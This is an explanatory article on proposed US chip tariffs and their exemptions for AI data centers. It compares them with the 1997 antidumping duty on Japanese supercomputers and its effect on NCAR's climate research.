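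The January rules protect many small buyers through separate exemptions for startups, research and public-sector use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, which cites a Politico report, Commerce Department officials have said privately that the January exemptions may not carry over to a wider tariff. If the department dropped all of them, large and small buyers would face the same rate. Small buyers would be worst off if it kept only the exemption for large data centers.

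In October, CCIA asked the government to remove the 100-megawatt minimum, keep the exemption in any future chip tariff, and extend it to the planned Section 301 duties. CCIA's large members would benefit most from keeping the exemption, and smaller builders from removing the minimum.

#### Relief tied to US chip plants

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors limiting each company's duty-free chip imports based on how much it has promised to produce in the United States, four sources told Politico. Chipmakers would receive the tariff relief and could decide whether to share it with their customers.

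Suppose American companies import 100 chips from one manufacturer at $100 each, and 60 of them are exempt from a 25% tariff. If buyers will pay $125 for a taxed chip, the manufacturer can charge $125 for an exempt one too. It keeps an extra $1,500, the government collects $1,000 on the other 40 chips, and the exemption saves AI developers nothing. The manufacturer could instead sell the exempt chips for $100 to its most important customers, who would pay 20% less than everyone else.

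Developers would get the full saving only if the quota was large enough to cover nearly all imports. Otherwise, a company with a small order, such as a startup designing its own accelerator, might get no duty-free chips. Nvidia also relies on outside factories, but it buys enough from TSMC to have a much better chance of getting part of TSMC's quota.

#### The case for these conditions

The government's main argument is about security. According to the January proclamation in the Federal Register, the commerce secretary found that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. A war or blockade around Taiwan could interrupt the supply of advanced chips and delay frontier training far longer than a tariff would. On this view, somewhat higher prices now are worth paying to protect against such an interruption.

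Tying relief to investment also avoids taxing companies that do what the government wants. In an interview reported in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick compared the plan to the administration's approach to pharmaceuticals, which gave tariff relief to companies that built in the United States.

A minimum data-center size makes the exemption easier to enforce, because officials can check a limited number of large sites rather than thousands of small importers, some of whom might claim the exemption and then resell the chips abroad. It also directs the relief to the sites that contribute most to American AI capacity.

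The timing weakens the security argument. Stan points out that chip plants take years to build, while companies are building data centers now. Buyers would pay the premium long before they got the protection. The government could also subsidize chip plants, which wouldn't put small AI developers at a disadvantage but would cost taxpayers money, whereas tariffs raise revenue.

### The 1997 duty on Japanese supercomputers

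The United States has already kept some of its researchers from buying the fastest computers for their work. In 1995 the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a weather and climate center in Boulder, Colorado, needed much more computing power to run detailed climate simulations. It invited 14 manufacturers to bid to supply a supercomputer, with a budget of $35.25 million over five years.

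In 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) chose four SX-4 machines from the Japanese company NEC over an offer from Cray, the only American maker of vector supercomputers. Vector supercomputers apply one instruction to a long series of numbers at once, which suited climate models well. Bill Buzbee, NCAR's head of computing, gave its reasons in letters and testimony printed in the National Research Council's *Capacity of U.S. Climate Modeling to Support Climate Change Assessment Activities* (1998). He called the SX-4 by far the fastest computer NCAR's parent organization had ever evaluated. NCAR could test only one of the eight machines Cray offered, and that machine made up about 10% of the offer's total capacity.

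Cray filed a complaint on 29 July 1996, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade. Cray argued that NEC was selling far below its production costs to get a foothold in the American market. The Commerce Department agreed in August 1997. The duty order in the Federal Register lists rates of 454% for NEC, 173.08% for Fujitsu, and 313.54% for other Japanese manufacturers. With the duty, a $10 million NEC machine would have cost more than $55 million.

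La Rocque and Odessey (2001), in *Commerce Revokes Antidumping Order on Japanese Supercomputers*, report that NCAR canceled its purchase weeks before the August decision, after the National Science Foundation declined to help pay for it. The duty therefore didn't directly stop the deal, but the case had already been open for a year, and the duty then ruled out any later purchase of a Japanese machine at a normal price.

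#### How far NCAR fell behind

Buzbee compared the speeds that weather and climate centers could sustain on a single program, in billions of calculations a second, around the beginning of 1998:

| Center | Computer | Sustained speed |
|---|---|---|
| European forecasting center | Fujitsu | 80–100 |
| Canada | NEC | 40–50 |
| UK Met Office | Cray, US-made | About 35 |
| Australia | NEC | 20–25 |
| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, US | Cray | 15 |
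| NCAR, US | Cray | 5 |

NCAR kept its old Cray and ordered an American system with 128 ordinary microprocessors, which it expected to be about as fast as the Cray. It could still run its existing climate model, but it had to put off the next version, which needed about 20 billion calculations a second. A single SX-4 could have come very close to that speed in 1996, while NCAR didn't expect larger American systems to approach it until 1999 or 2000.

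NCAR therefore had roughly a quarter of the computing power it could have had, which put it about three years behind. In frontier AI today, a fourfold shortfall would take only about ten months to make up. NCAR's computing power was growing much more slowly, by the equivalent of about 60% a year, which is close to what an AI developer with a flat budget can expect now.

The British Met Office's machine was American-made and seven times as fast as NCAR's, so the duty wasn't the only reason for the gap. But it needed about 700 processors and wasn't yet in regular use.

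#### What reviewers concluded

The National Research Council found in 1998 that the duty had "severely hampered" climate researchers' access to the most powerful computers. It considered the lack of national coordination and staff funding at least as important.

A federal working group reached a similar conclusion two years later. USGCRP's *High-End Climate Science* (2000) described Japanese vector machines as essentially unavailable to American researchers and expected the United States to remain behind for at least three to five years. The group thought buying Japanese machines was the only quick way to narrow the gap. But it also found too little investment in software, a shortage of qualified staff and a federal policy that favored computers built from many ordinary processors. According to Route Fifty's *NASA scientist makes dire supercomputing prediction* (1999), the group's chair,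 NASA scientist Richard Rood, had estimated that adapting climate software to those computers would take three to five years.

#### How the duty ended

NEC challenged the case in court. In December 1998 a judge told the US International Trade Commission to reconsider its finding that Japanese imports threatened American industry, but the commission reached the same conclusion (USITC).

Cray eventually made a deal with NEC that gave it ten-year rights to sell NEC's vector machines and a $25 million investment, as Route Fifty's *Scientists call for a climate research agency* (2001) reported. At Cray's request, the Commerce Department revoked the duty in May 2001 and refunded anything collected since the previous October.

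By then, many customers no longer needed vector machines because they could get the same results by connecting large numbers of ordinary computers. A Cray spokesman said that IBM and Compaq, which sold such systems, had probably gained more from the duty than Cray had.
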